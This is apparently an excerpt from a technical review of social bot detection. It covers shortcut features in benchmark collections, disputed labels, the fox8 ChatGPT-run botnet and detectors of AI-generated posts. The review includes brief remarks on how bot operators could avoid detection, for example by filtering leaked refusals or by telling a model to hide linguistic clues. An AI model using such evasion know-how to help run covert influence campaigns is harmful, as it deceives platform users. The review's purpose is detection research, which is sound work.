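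An accuracy of 59.6% is poor, since calling every labelled account in TwiBot-20 a bot would be right 55.7% of the time. But the team most likely ran Kudugunta and Ferrara's separate classifier for whole accounts, which uses profile features, instead of the LSTM. Their table lists the method as using only profile features, and their rules would also have classed it as text-based if it read tweets. The table also gives the method scores on five collections that contain no tweets.

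A year earlier, a team with several of the same members had reported 81.74% on TwiBot-20 for what they described as an LSTM combined with profile data. This was in the paper that introduced the collection, by Feng and colleagues. Their other two scores make it possible to reconstruct the result. F1 was 0.7517, and the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely predictions follow the labels on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.6710. The test set was a tenth of the 11,826 labelled accounts. If F1 refers to finding humans rather than bots, all three scores fit these counts:

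| | Flagged as bots | Classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| 640 bots | 640 | 0 |
| 543 humans | 216 | 327 |

A detector can catch every bot in this test set, while wrongly flagging 40% of the humans, simply by flagging every account without Twitter's verification badge. This rule can't miss a bot because Feng and colleagues automatically labelled every account with a badge as human. Hays and colleagues tried it on the same test set and report an accuracy of 0.82, an F1 for bots of 0.86, and an average of the true positive and true negative rates of 0.80. The counts in the table give the same three values.

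The classifier had therefore probably learned to rely on the badge and gained nothing from the tweets. The badge alone could explain why it scored ten percentage points higher than Wei and Nguyen's text-only network, a difference that Feng and colleagues took as evidence that detectors need more kinds of information.

Neither 59.59% nor 81.74% is therefore a good measure of how well the contextual LSTM reads tweets. The results for methods that use only text are more informative:

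| | Cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Nguyen's network | 89.3% | 71.3% | 70.2% |
| RoBERTa, a newer language model | 97.2% | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| Giving every account the same label | 75.8% | 55.7% | about 71% |

(The last figure is an estimate. A method that found almost no bots in TwiBot-22 was 70.6% accurate, so about 29% of the test accounts were probably bots, even though bots make up only 14% of the full collection.)

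On TwiBot-22, methods that read the text were hardly more accurate than labelling every account human. These tests were also easier than detecting a new botnet, because each method trained on other accounts from the same collection.

### How collections create shortcuts

The TwiBot-20 badge is one of several shortcuts that Hays and colleagues found in 2023. They trained small decision trees, each limited to four yes-or-no questions in a row, on the same types of data that the best published detectors had used. The trees came within about five percentage points of the best accuracy on seven of the ten collections with a published result.

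The questions often reflect how researchers built the collection. In one collection, the account's creation date was an important clue. The researchers had spent eight months from December 2009 catching active spammers, whose accounts tend to be short-lived, so few of the bots were more than a month old. The "earthquake" question works for a similar reason on Cresci-2017, which provided the LSTM's training data.

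A simple rule that works isn't necessarily a shortcut, since bots might really be that easy to recognise. In that case, a classifier that learned from one collection should also work on the others. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all the collections but one, using only four counts from the profile, and tested them on the one they had left out. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, for which guessing gives 50%:

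| Collection left out | On the collections used in training | On the one left out |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 78% | 55% |
| Stock-market accounts, 2018 | 75% | 56% |
| Gilani-2017 | 78% | 52% |
| Cresci-2017 | 75% | 84% |
| Cresci-2015 | 78% | 83% |

The good results on the two Cresci collections are unreliable because both contain the same set of fake followers, so leaving out one collection still leaves some of its accounts in the training data. In most other cases, the classifiers did about as well as guessing.

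Botometer's developers had responded to this problem by training a separate classifier for each type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers, and combining them. This approach helps only if bots of the same type resemble each other across collections. Hays and colleagues found that a small decision tree could identify which of seven collections a spammer came from, with 97% accuracy. One clue was language, because the retweeters of the candidate in Rome often tweeted in Italian, while other spammers used English or posted only links. A text classifier could easily have used the same clue, which strengthens the suspicion that language inflated the LSTM's score.

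Hays and colleagues conclude that adding more collections of the same sort won't solve the problem. Their transfer test used counts rather than text, so it doesn't directly measure how badly a text classifier would do.

### Disputed labels and people flagged as bots

Even a varied collection of accounts depends on accurate labels, and most of these labels come from people who judged the accounts by looking at them. Annotators often agree with one another but can still be wrong. In the experiment that Cresci described, people missed most of the newer bots, so a collection based on such judgments would label the missed bots as human. Hays and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to suspect accounts whose opinions they disagreed with.

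The critics Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil looked up individual accounts in popular collections and, according to Hays and colleagues, found many real people labeled "bot". Botometer's developers published a collection of accounts that users had reported as misclassified, with 380 labeled "human" and 139 labeled "bot". This suggests that most complaints were about people whom Botometer had taken for bots. The collection doesn't show Botometer's error rate, because users don't report the accounts it classifies correctly. Examples that critics pick by hand don't show an error rate either.

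Part of the dispute is about definitions. Cresci and colleagues count a partly automated account as a bot, so by their definition a classifier is correct when it flags a real person who lets an app post prayers for them. Critics worried about false accusations will call that a mistake. According to Reubold and colleagues, Twitter itself objected to sorting accounts into bots and humans, saying that binary judgments could "poison our public discourse".

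Other bot researchers have tried to improve the labels. For TwiBot-20, five paid workers judged each account, and at least four had to agree. The researchers sent questions to the owners of uncertain accounts, examined the remaining cases themselves, and discarded those on which they couldn't agree. But in 2022, Feng and colleagues said this kind of crowdsourcing was noisy and prone to false positives. For TwiBot-22, they asked 17 researchers from their own group to label 1,000 accounts, then used those labels to help label a million.

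The labels used as ground truth for nearly all of TwiBot-22 are the output of a bot detector. Eight hand-written rules, which looked for things like spam keywords and verification badges, and seven trained classifiers each voted on the accounts. A program called Snorkel estimated how reliable each one was and combined the votes, and a final network was trained on the result.

This could favour similar detectors. Three of the seven classifiers use the network of follows in much the same way as the three most accurate methods on TwiBot-22. Methods that use this network also did best on TwiBot-20, where people supplied the labels, so the labelling of TwiBot-22 can't fully explain their advantage.

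Feng and colleagues report that the final labels agreed with the experts 90.5% of the time on accounts set aside for testing. On the 1,000 expert-labelled accounts, one detector was 91.9% accurate but found only 34.5% of the bots, with a precision of 76.2%. These figures are consistent only if the experts labelled about 11% of the accounts as bots, so calling every account human would agree with them about 89% of the time, nearly as often as the final labels did.

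*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) repeats the result as a finding that the new labels are 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20's. The difference seems to come from subtracting 80%, which was the score TwiBot-20's paid workers had to reach on accounts with known answers, not a measured accuracy of the final labels.

### Summarising the posts before classifying them

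If detectors fail because they learn the peculiarities of each collection, one remedy is to train them to ignore those peculiarities. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, combine this idea with summaries of each account's posts. Their system, MGDIL, works as follows:

1. It writes the profile out as text, with a placeholder such as "unknown" for any missing item. This lets it use collections that record different things.
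2. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 summarises the posts in five respects: subject, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. It chooses from fixed categories, so an account might come out as "cryptocurrency, negative, hostile, informal, sharing information".
3. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads the profile and the summary and turns them into a list of numbers, from which a classifier decides whether the account is a bot.
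4. A second classifier tries to guess from the same numbers which collection the account came from. Training adjusts the language model so that this guess becomes harder.
5. A further step moves bots from different collections closer together, does the same for humans, and pushes the two classes apart.

Training combines the last three steps in one quantity:

total loss = bot-or-human loss + 0.2 × collection loss + 0.2 × grouping loss.

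The system reverses the correction from the collection loss before passing it back to the language model. The second classifier still learns to identify the collection, while the language model learns to remove the clues that classifier uses.

Qiao and colleagues trained MGDIL on 13 collections from before 2020 and tested it on TwiBot-20 and on Fox-2023, a botnet that used a language model to write its posts:

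| Method | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, posts only | 52.7% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted without training | 57.4% | 80.0% |
| MGDIL, profile only | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| MGDIL, profile and summaries | 79.8% | 96.4% |

RoBERTa's results on TwiBot-20 may be the clearest evidence in these studies that text classifiers recognise particular botnets rather than bots in general. It scored 75.5% in the 2022 comparison, where it was trained on accounts from TwiBot-20. When another team trained it on older collections, it scored 23 percentage points lower, slightly worse than a program that calls every account a bot. The two teams' setups also differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

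The summaries suggest that old text is a poor guide because bots' posts differ between collections. Bots in the two Cresci collections were mostly calm and often posted personal updates. Those in TwiBot-20 were more hostile, and those in Fox-2023 mainly spread information and opinions, often emotionally or aggressively. MGDIL was less accurate when given the raw posts instead of the summaries, possibly because the posts contain so much irrelevant detail.

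The summaries raised accuracy on Fox-2023 by six percentage points, which is encouraging because MGDIL had trained only on older bots. They made no difference on TwiBot-20. One likely reason is that only two of the 13 training collections, Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017, contain histories of posts, so MGDIL could learn how bots write from only a few kinds of bot.

MGDIL's result on TwiBot-20 is also below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got by checking for a verification badge. Their rule came from TwiBot-20, which MGDIL was not trained on. But MGDIL's training data include a collection of verified accounts and another of celebrities, all labelled human, so it could have learned much the same rule. Testing MGDIL with verification status hidden would show how much it depends on that information.

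Qiao and colleagues instead hid profile items at random. Hiding 20% of the available items lowered MGDIL's accuracy on TwiBot-20 from 79.8% to 74.1%, and hiding 60% lowered it to 63.7%. On Fox-2023, accuracy was still 82.5% with 60% hidden, but the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans fell from 94% to 56%, so MGDIL classified bots, humans or both poorly. A method that depends this much on profiles will have trouble on platforms that show outsiders little more than the posts.

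It's also hard to tell how much steps 4 and 5, which try to remove each collection's peculiarities, helped. When Qiao and colleagues left them out, the average F1 on Fox-2023 fell from 94% to 89%. In their main comparison, a version they also describe as lacking those steps scored only 70%, and its results varied widely between training runs. On TwiBot-20, removing the steps lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in both comparisons, and even the full system misclassified one account in five.

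## Posts written by language models: the fox8 botnet and an imitation experiment

Fox-2023, one of the two collections that Qiao and colleagues used to test MGDIL, comes from a Twitter botnet called fox8. Its operator had ChatGPT write posts and replies, and researchers found the botnet only because the bots sometimes posted ChatGPT's refusals. Detectors from 2023 could hardly distinguish these bots from people. A detector from 2026 ranks them above human accounts almost perfectly when it pools many posts from each account, but it does much worse on single posts.

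### How refusals exposed fox8

When ChatGPT declined a request in early 2023, its answer often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They looked closely at 100 of the accounts and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written and that the other 24 were probably bots.

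Some of the bots linked to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Yang and Menczer selected every account in their results that had linked to any of the three, and found 1,140 bots. All three domains were registered within two days in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from real publishers and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. The refusals led Yang and Menczer to the botnet, but they identified its accounts by comparing links, much as Grier and colleagues had done in 2010.

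Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. They had 74 followers and 150 tweets on average, most were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. About 26% of their posts were original tweets, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. They stood out more as a group, because each bot had about 14 of the others among its followers and they all mixed tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions, while people varied widely. Most of what they promoted was related to cryptocurrency.

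Yang and Menczer found 1,205 posts that revealed the accounts were bots, about one per account and less than 1% of the bots' posts. In 81% of these, ChatGPT refused to write something harmful or hateful. In another 12%, the operator's software had prompted ChatGPT to do something it couldn't, such as open Twitter to read the tweet it was supposed to answer.

An operator could have prevented nearly all of this by discarding any post that contained "language model", or by using an openly available model without ChatGPT's restrictions. In an article that Stuff republished, Menczer calls the programmers "a bit sloppy" and expects that better ones escaped notice. Fox8 is therefore a sample of careless operators. If 24% of all 9,112 accounts were bots, there would have been about 2,200 bots, about half of them in fox8. This estimate does not measure how many bots never posted a refusal.

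### What detectors made of fox8 in 2023

Botometer scored nearly all the fox8 accounts in the human half of its scale, so its true positive rate was close to zero. Its developers trained it before ChatGPT existed, and few of its features would reveal who wrote the text.

Yang and Menczer also tried two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero classified even the refusals as human-written. OpenAI's classifier officially required at least 1,000 characters, far more than a tweet, so they first joined each account's tweets into one text, and it classified most of these as human-written too. When they found a way to submit tweets one at a time, it rated the refusals as very likely to be AI-written, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged across the whole scale.

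They then averaged the classifier's scores over each account's tweets. For comparison they used 1,140 human accounts from four older collections:

| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, from 0 to 100 | 57.7 | 48.6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 9.7 |

The best cut-off, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84 but many false alarms. If the averages roughly followed normal distributions, this cut-off would catch 97% of the bots and wrongly flag 34% of the humans, rates that produce the same F1 score.

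A test on random Twitter accounts in May 2023 confirmed the problem. Of 1,986 accounts with at least one suitable tweet, the method flagged 815, or 41%. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" received more than 60 points from the classifier. OpenAI has since withdrawn the classifier.

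### Imitating real users to train a detector

An AI-text detector needs examples of what it is supposed to find, and most collections of generated text consist of essays, news articles or reworded posts. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, instead had language models imitate particular people in real discussions. Menczer is one of the team. They took users with at least 15 threads each from 20 Reddit communities and 16 public Telegram chats, and processed each user as follows:

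1. Split the user's threads by date. Set aside the most recent half, up to 20 threads, as the ones to imitate, and use only the older threads to learn about the user.
2. Give up to ten of the older threads to a language model, which writes a persona: a short description, the languages the user writes in, and topics the user likes and dislikes.
3. For each thread to imitate, find the five older threads closest to it in meaning, to show how the user behaves in similar discussions.
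4. Give another model the persona and the discussion, with or without the five older threads. Ask it to write what the user would have posted at that point, in about as many words as the real message.
5. Replace long dashes and curly quotation marks with plain ones, unless the user had used them before. Discard messages in the wrong language or with traces of the instructions.

A version of Google's Gemma with 8 billion parameters and a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 235 billion wrote the imitations, up to four for each real message. The 73,521 real messages came from 6,326 users and yielded 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages.

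Both messages in a pair reply to the same discussion at the same point, so a detector can't succeed just by learning which subjects bots post about. The team also put each user's messages entirely in either the training data or the test data.

However, the test data come from the same two generators and the same instructions as the training data, so a high score shows that a detector can recognise these two models imitating new people. Fox8 is a harder test because ChatGPT wrote its posts, for a different purpose and on a different platform.

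### Scores for messages and for accounts

Trokhymovych and colleagues compared three kinds of detector. The first kind needs no training on labelled examples. Among these, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since generated text tends to be more predictable. GECScore has a language model correct the text's grammar and measures how much changes, since people usually make more mistakes. The second kind, with two detectors, was trained on earlier collections of generated text. The team trained the remaining four detectors on its own pairs. One of these uses counts of linguistic features, and the other three use small multilingual language models that read the text directly.

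These are the AUCs:

| Detector | Imitations, single messages | Fox8, single messages | Fox8, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Trained on reworded posts (MultiSocial) | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Trained on English posts and articles (OSM-Det) | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Trained on the imitations, linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
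| Trained on the imitations, mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Trained on the imitations, Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Trained on the imitations, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The detectors trained on earlier collections had scored 0.974 and 0.999 on text from those collections. Like the older bot detectors, they did well on their own collections and worse on others. The new detectors do better on fox8 than the older ones, but their scores still drop a lot. With an AUC of 0.722 and normally distributed scores, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of people's posts would catch only about a fifth of the bots' posts, which is far too few to justify using it to delete individual messages.

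The fox8 figures may also overstate how well the detectors work. The human posts in that collection were written years before ChatGPT, so no modern language model wrote them, but they differ from the bots' posts in date and subject. The detectors' training pairs matched in subject, so they are unlikely to have learned to treat talk of cryptocurrency as suspicious. But casual tweets from 2017 might still be easier for them to recognise as human than a cryptocurrency enthusiast's posts from 2023. A better comparison would use posts by people who were discussing cryptocurrency at the same time as the bots.

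### Short messages, larger models and past conversations

On the imitations, detection depended on what the detector had to read and on how the operator had produced it. These are the results for XLM-RoBERTa:

| Messages tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 0.920 |
| 50–150 characters | 0.976 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.990 |
| Written by the smaller model, Gemma | 0.978 |
| Written by the larger model, Qwen | 0.961 |
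| Written without the user's past threads | 0.986 |
| Written with the user's past threads | 0.953 |
| In Chinese | 0.733 |
| In each of the other 16 languages | 0.932–0.984 |

Adding just five of a user's old conversations to the prompt more than tripled the chance that the detector ranks a random pair the wrong way round (1 minus the AUC), from 1.4% to 4.7%. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that an operator with more resources could train a model on a user's entire history, though they didn't try this.

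The effect of model size is less certain, because the two generators come from different companies and differ in more than size. The result is still a concern, since bot operators now have access to much stronger models than either. The team recommends retraining detectors regularly on text from the newest models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who repeatedly ordered batches of comments in a colloquial tone with tight character limits. Detectors are least reliable on short, colloquial text of this kind.

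### Why pooling an account's posts helps

Trokhymovych and colleagues scored each account by averaging the scores of its messages. For mBERT, averaging raised the AUC on fox8 from 0.720 to 0.989, and 20 messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Yang and Menczer had used the same method three years earlier with a weaker detector.

A simple model shows why it works. Suppose that the scores of people's messages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that bots' messages have the same spread but score *d* higher on average. Then

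AUC for one message = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to *d* = 0.82, so the two groups overlap heavily. Averaging *n* independent messages leaves the gap at 0.82 but divides the standard deviation by √*n*:

AUC for *n* messages = Φ(*d* × √*n* / √2).

With 20 messages, this is Φ(2.61), or about 0.995. The observed value is 0.97, which the formula gives for only about 10 messages. It is probably lower because messages from one account aren't independent. Someone who writes carefully punctuated prose will do so in most of their posts, so a detector that mistakes one of them for generated text will often mistake the next one too. Averaging over posts reduces random errors but doesn't remove errors caused by the author's usual style.

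The dependence doesn't have to be strong. If the scores of any two messages from the same account have a correlation of ρ, then *n* messages are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 20 messages are worth about 10, which fits the result. But no number of messages would be worth more than 20 independent ones, so the AUC could never rise above 0.995. Real scores won't follow normal distributions exactly, so the correlation is only a rough estimate.

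The same reasoning may explain why Gemma 3 was marginally the best detector for single messages but the worst of the three language models for accounts. Under this model, an account's messages were equivalent to about 15 independent ones for mBERT but only 7 for Gemma 3, which suggests that Gemma 3's mistakes were concentrated on particular accounts. A detector's score for single posts is therefore a poor guide to its performance on accounts.

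An AUC of 0.989 would still leave a platform with many false alarms. If the scores for bots and people followed normal distributions of equal spread, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of people would catch about 82% of the bots. If 1% of accounts were bots like these, 55% of the flagged accounts would belong to people, mostly those who write somewhat like ChatGPT. Pooling also works only after an account has posted enough, so it can't stop the first message from a hijacked account.

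### TRACE-Bot: adding the profile and the rhythm of posting

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combine AI-text scores with other information about the account. Their system has two channels:

- The language model GPT-2 reads the text of the profile, such as the name, the self-description and the location, and turns it into a list of numbers.
- A small neural network takes numerical information: counts from the profile, the account's pattern of actions, and AI-text scores for its tweets.

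TRACE-Bot records the pattern of an account's actions as a string of letters that stand for original tweets, retweets and replies. Like Ariyarathne and colleagues, it uses compression to measure how repetitive the string is. It gets AI-text scores by running Fast-DetectGPT and an older detector, GLTR, on every tweet, then records the average, spread, maximum and minimum of the scores and the share of tweets that score above a threshold. A final network classifies the account from both channels.

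Wang and colleagues used the fox8 collection and BotSim-24, in which language models ran bots in a simulated social network. They trained on 60% of the accounts in each, used 20% to tune the system and tested it on the rest:

| | Fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| True positive rate | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 1.8% | 4.5% |

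On fox8, this means the system made seven mistakes on 456 accounts, missing three bots and flagging four people as bots. The BotSim-24 figures fit a test set of 200 bots and 200 humans, but Wang and colleagues say they kept the collection's original mix for testing, which would have meant almost two bots for every human.

It would be easy to conclude that combining AI-text scores with behavior solves the problem, but the system's own tests don't support that. Wang and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, and then two:

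| Information used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Everything except AI-text scores | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Pattern of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone did as well as the full TRACE-Bot system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. On fox8, leaving out the AI-text scores led to two more errors among 456 accounts, which could be chance. TRACE-Bot therefore worked mainly as a profile classifier in these tests, and its text channel does not read the posts.

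The profiles were probably easy to classify because of how Yang and Menczer assembled the collection. One operator created all the bots, and their self-descriptions commonly mention cryptocurrency. The example account that Wang and colleagues give has the display name "BTC Hope" and a description full of cryptocurrency hashtags. The humans come from four collections made years earlier for other purposes. A network trained on 60% of such accounts would recognise most of the others without learning anything about how language models write.

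TRACE-Bot's 98.5% accuracy also can't be compared directly with mBERT's AUC of 0.989, because they are different measures and only TRACE-Bot was trained on fox8 accounts. Older detectors failed on botnets missing from their training data, and Wang and colleagues didn't test TRACE-Bot on one. MGDIL was tested that way, and was only slightly less accurate on fox8.

### What language models change for the older methods

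The studies above measured how well detectors recognise generated text. None of them ran Tangram, COMPA or the contextual LSTM on posts from a language model, so the effect of such posts on those systems must mostly be inferred.

**Templates.** A language model can word the same claim in thousands of ways, with no fixed order of parts. Using one to write template-based spam would produce the kind of paraphrases that Tangram already struggled with. Tangram would probably miss most of these posts, but nobody has measured how many four-word phrases the generated posts in a real campaign share. Operators who reuse one prompt may get more repetition than they expect. In the extreme case of ChatGPT's refusals, so many bots posted nearly the same sentence that Tangram could easily have built a template from them.

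**Departures from an account's habits.** Trokhymovych and colleagues found that a model can use a person's old conversations to write messages that are harder to recognise as generated, but they didn't test whether the messages match the person's behavioral profile. The method of Seyler and colleagues is probably more vulnerable to such imitation than COMPA's profiles, because it relies entirely on wording, while the profiles give most weight to the app that sent the message. COMPA's search for similar messages would suffer more than its profiles, because a hijacker could now send a different text from every account.

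The contextual LSTM learned from bots that advertised products and repeated a politician's tweets. It would probably miss fluent replies about ordinary subjects, which contain few of the same word patterns. RoBERTa's high accuracy on fox8 in Qiao and colleagues' test may not be evidence against this, because their other scores imply that their version of the collection had far more of one class, bots or humans, than the other. A classifier could therefore have reached a high accuracy by favouring the more common label.

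Operators also try to control these patterns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. One clue to their origin came from text that ChatGPT hadn't written. An article on the campaign's website called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light where a German or English writer would have written "traffic-light coalition" in their own language.

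Links were more common in the real messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected (4.2%) than in the imitations (0.6%). Giving the model past threads raised its rate from 0.3% to 0.9%. These figures are for a model that nobody asked to promote anything. An operator who wants visitors can have software add the link, as fox8's presumably did. The Russian campaign used ChatGPT mainly to promote articles on one website, that of a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute. Checking where links lead would still be useful against such a campaign.

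### Campaigns in 2026

The operations that OpenAI reported during 2026 suggest that language models have changed how operators write more than how they do the rest of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some use several AI models. A detector trained on one or two models may therefore have to classify text from other models within the same campaign.

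The Chinese campaigns show that accounts can still be detected by their coordination. Several accounts on X posted variations of a false claim that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts, but it connected the accounts to one of the campaigns because they interacted with that campaign's accounts and quoted the same post by an unrelated user within hours. The accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X suspended them independently.

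Most of these posts attracted little attention. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports the same of batches of English and Persian comments from an Iranian operation. That operation had more success with articles it placed in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists, but no social bot detector would have examined those articles.

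OpenAI can see its users' prompts, which platforms and outside researchers can't. It can use them to connect an account to a campaign even if the posts look human. But it finds only operators who use its own models, and its reports give no error rates, so they can't show how an AI-text detector would perform on the posts.

### AI-written posts from people

Even a perfect AI-text detector could not reliably identify bots, because people also post AI-generated text. Yang and Menczer checked 100 accounts that had posted or shared text containing ChatGPT's stock phrase. About three quarters belonged to people, so treating every account as a bot would have given a precision of only 24%. That sample is unusual because many people were showing others what ChatGPT had said. But people who use a language model to translate their posts or correct their grammar may also trigger the detector, perhaps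 every day. Pooling makes this worse, because a person who consistently uses a language model will have a consistently high score.

A detector of generated text can also miss bots, because a bot that reposts headlines, as many on Reddit do, posts no generated text. Even among the fox8 accounts, retweets and quotes made up 38% of activity, and Yang and Menczer couldn't establish that ChatGPT had written all the rest.

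Some accounts in influence campaigns may not be bots. If an employee asks ChatGPT for 50 comments and pastes them into 50 fake accounts by hand, a language model writes the posts but no software controls the accounts. A reader couldn't tell from the posts alone whether a person or a program published them. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report did ask for code to automate logins and interactions, so at least some of them wanted to run their accounts as bots.

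A platform that bans deception needs to know whether an account is fake, though it may not matter whether a person or a program published the posts. An AI-text score is only weak evidence that an account is fake. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any case before a platform punishes the user.
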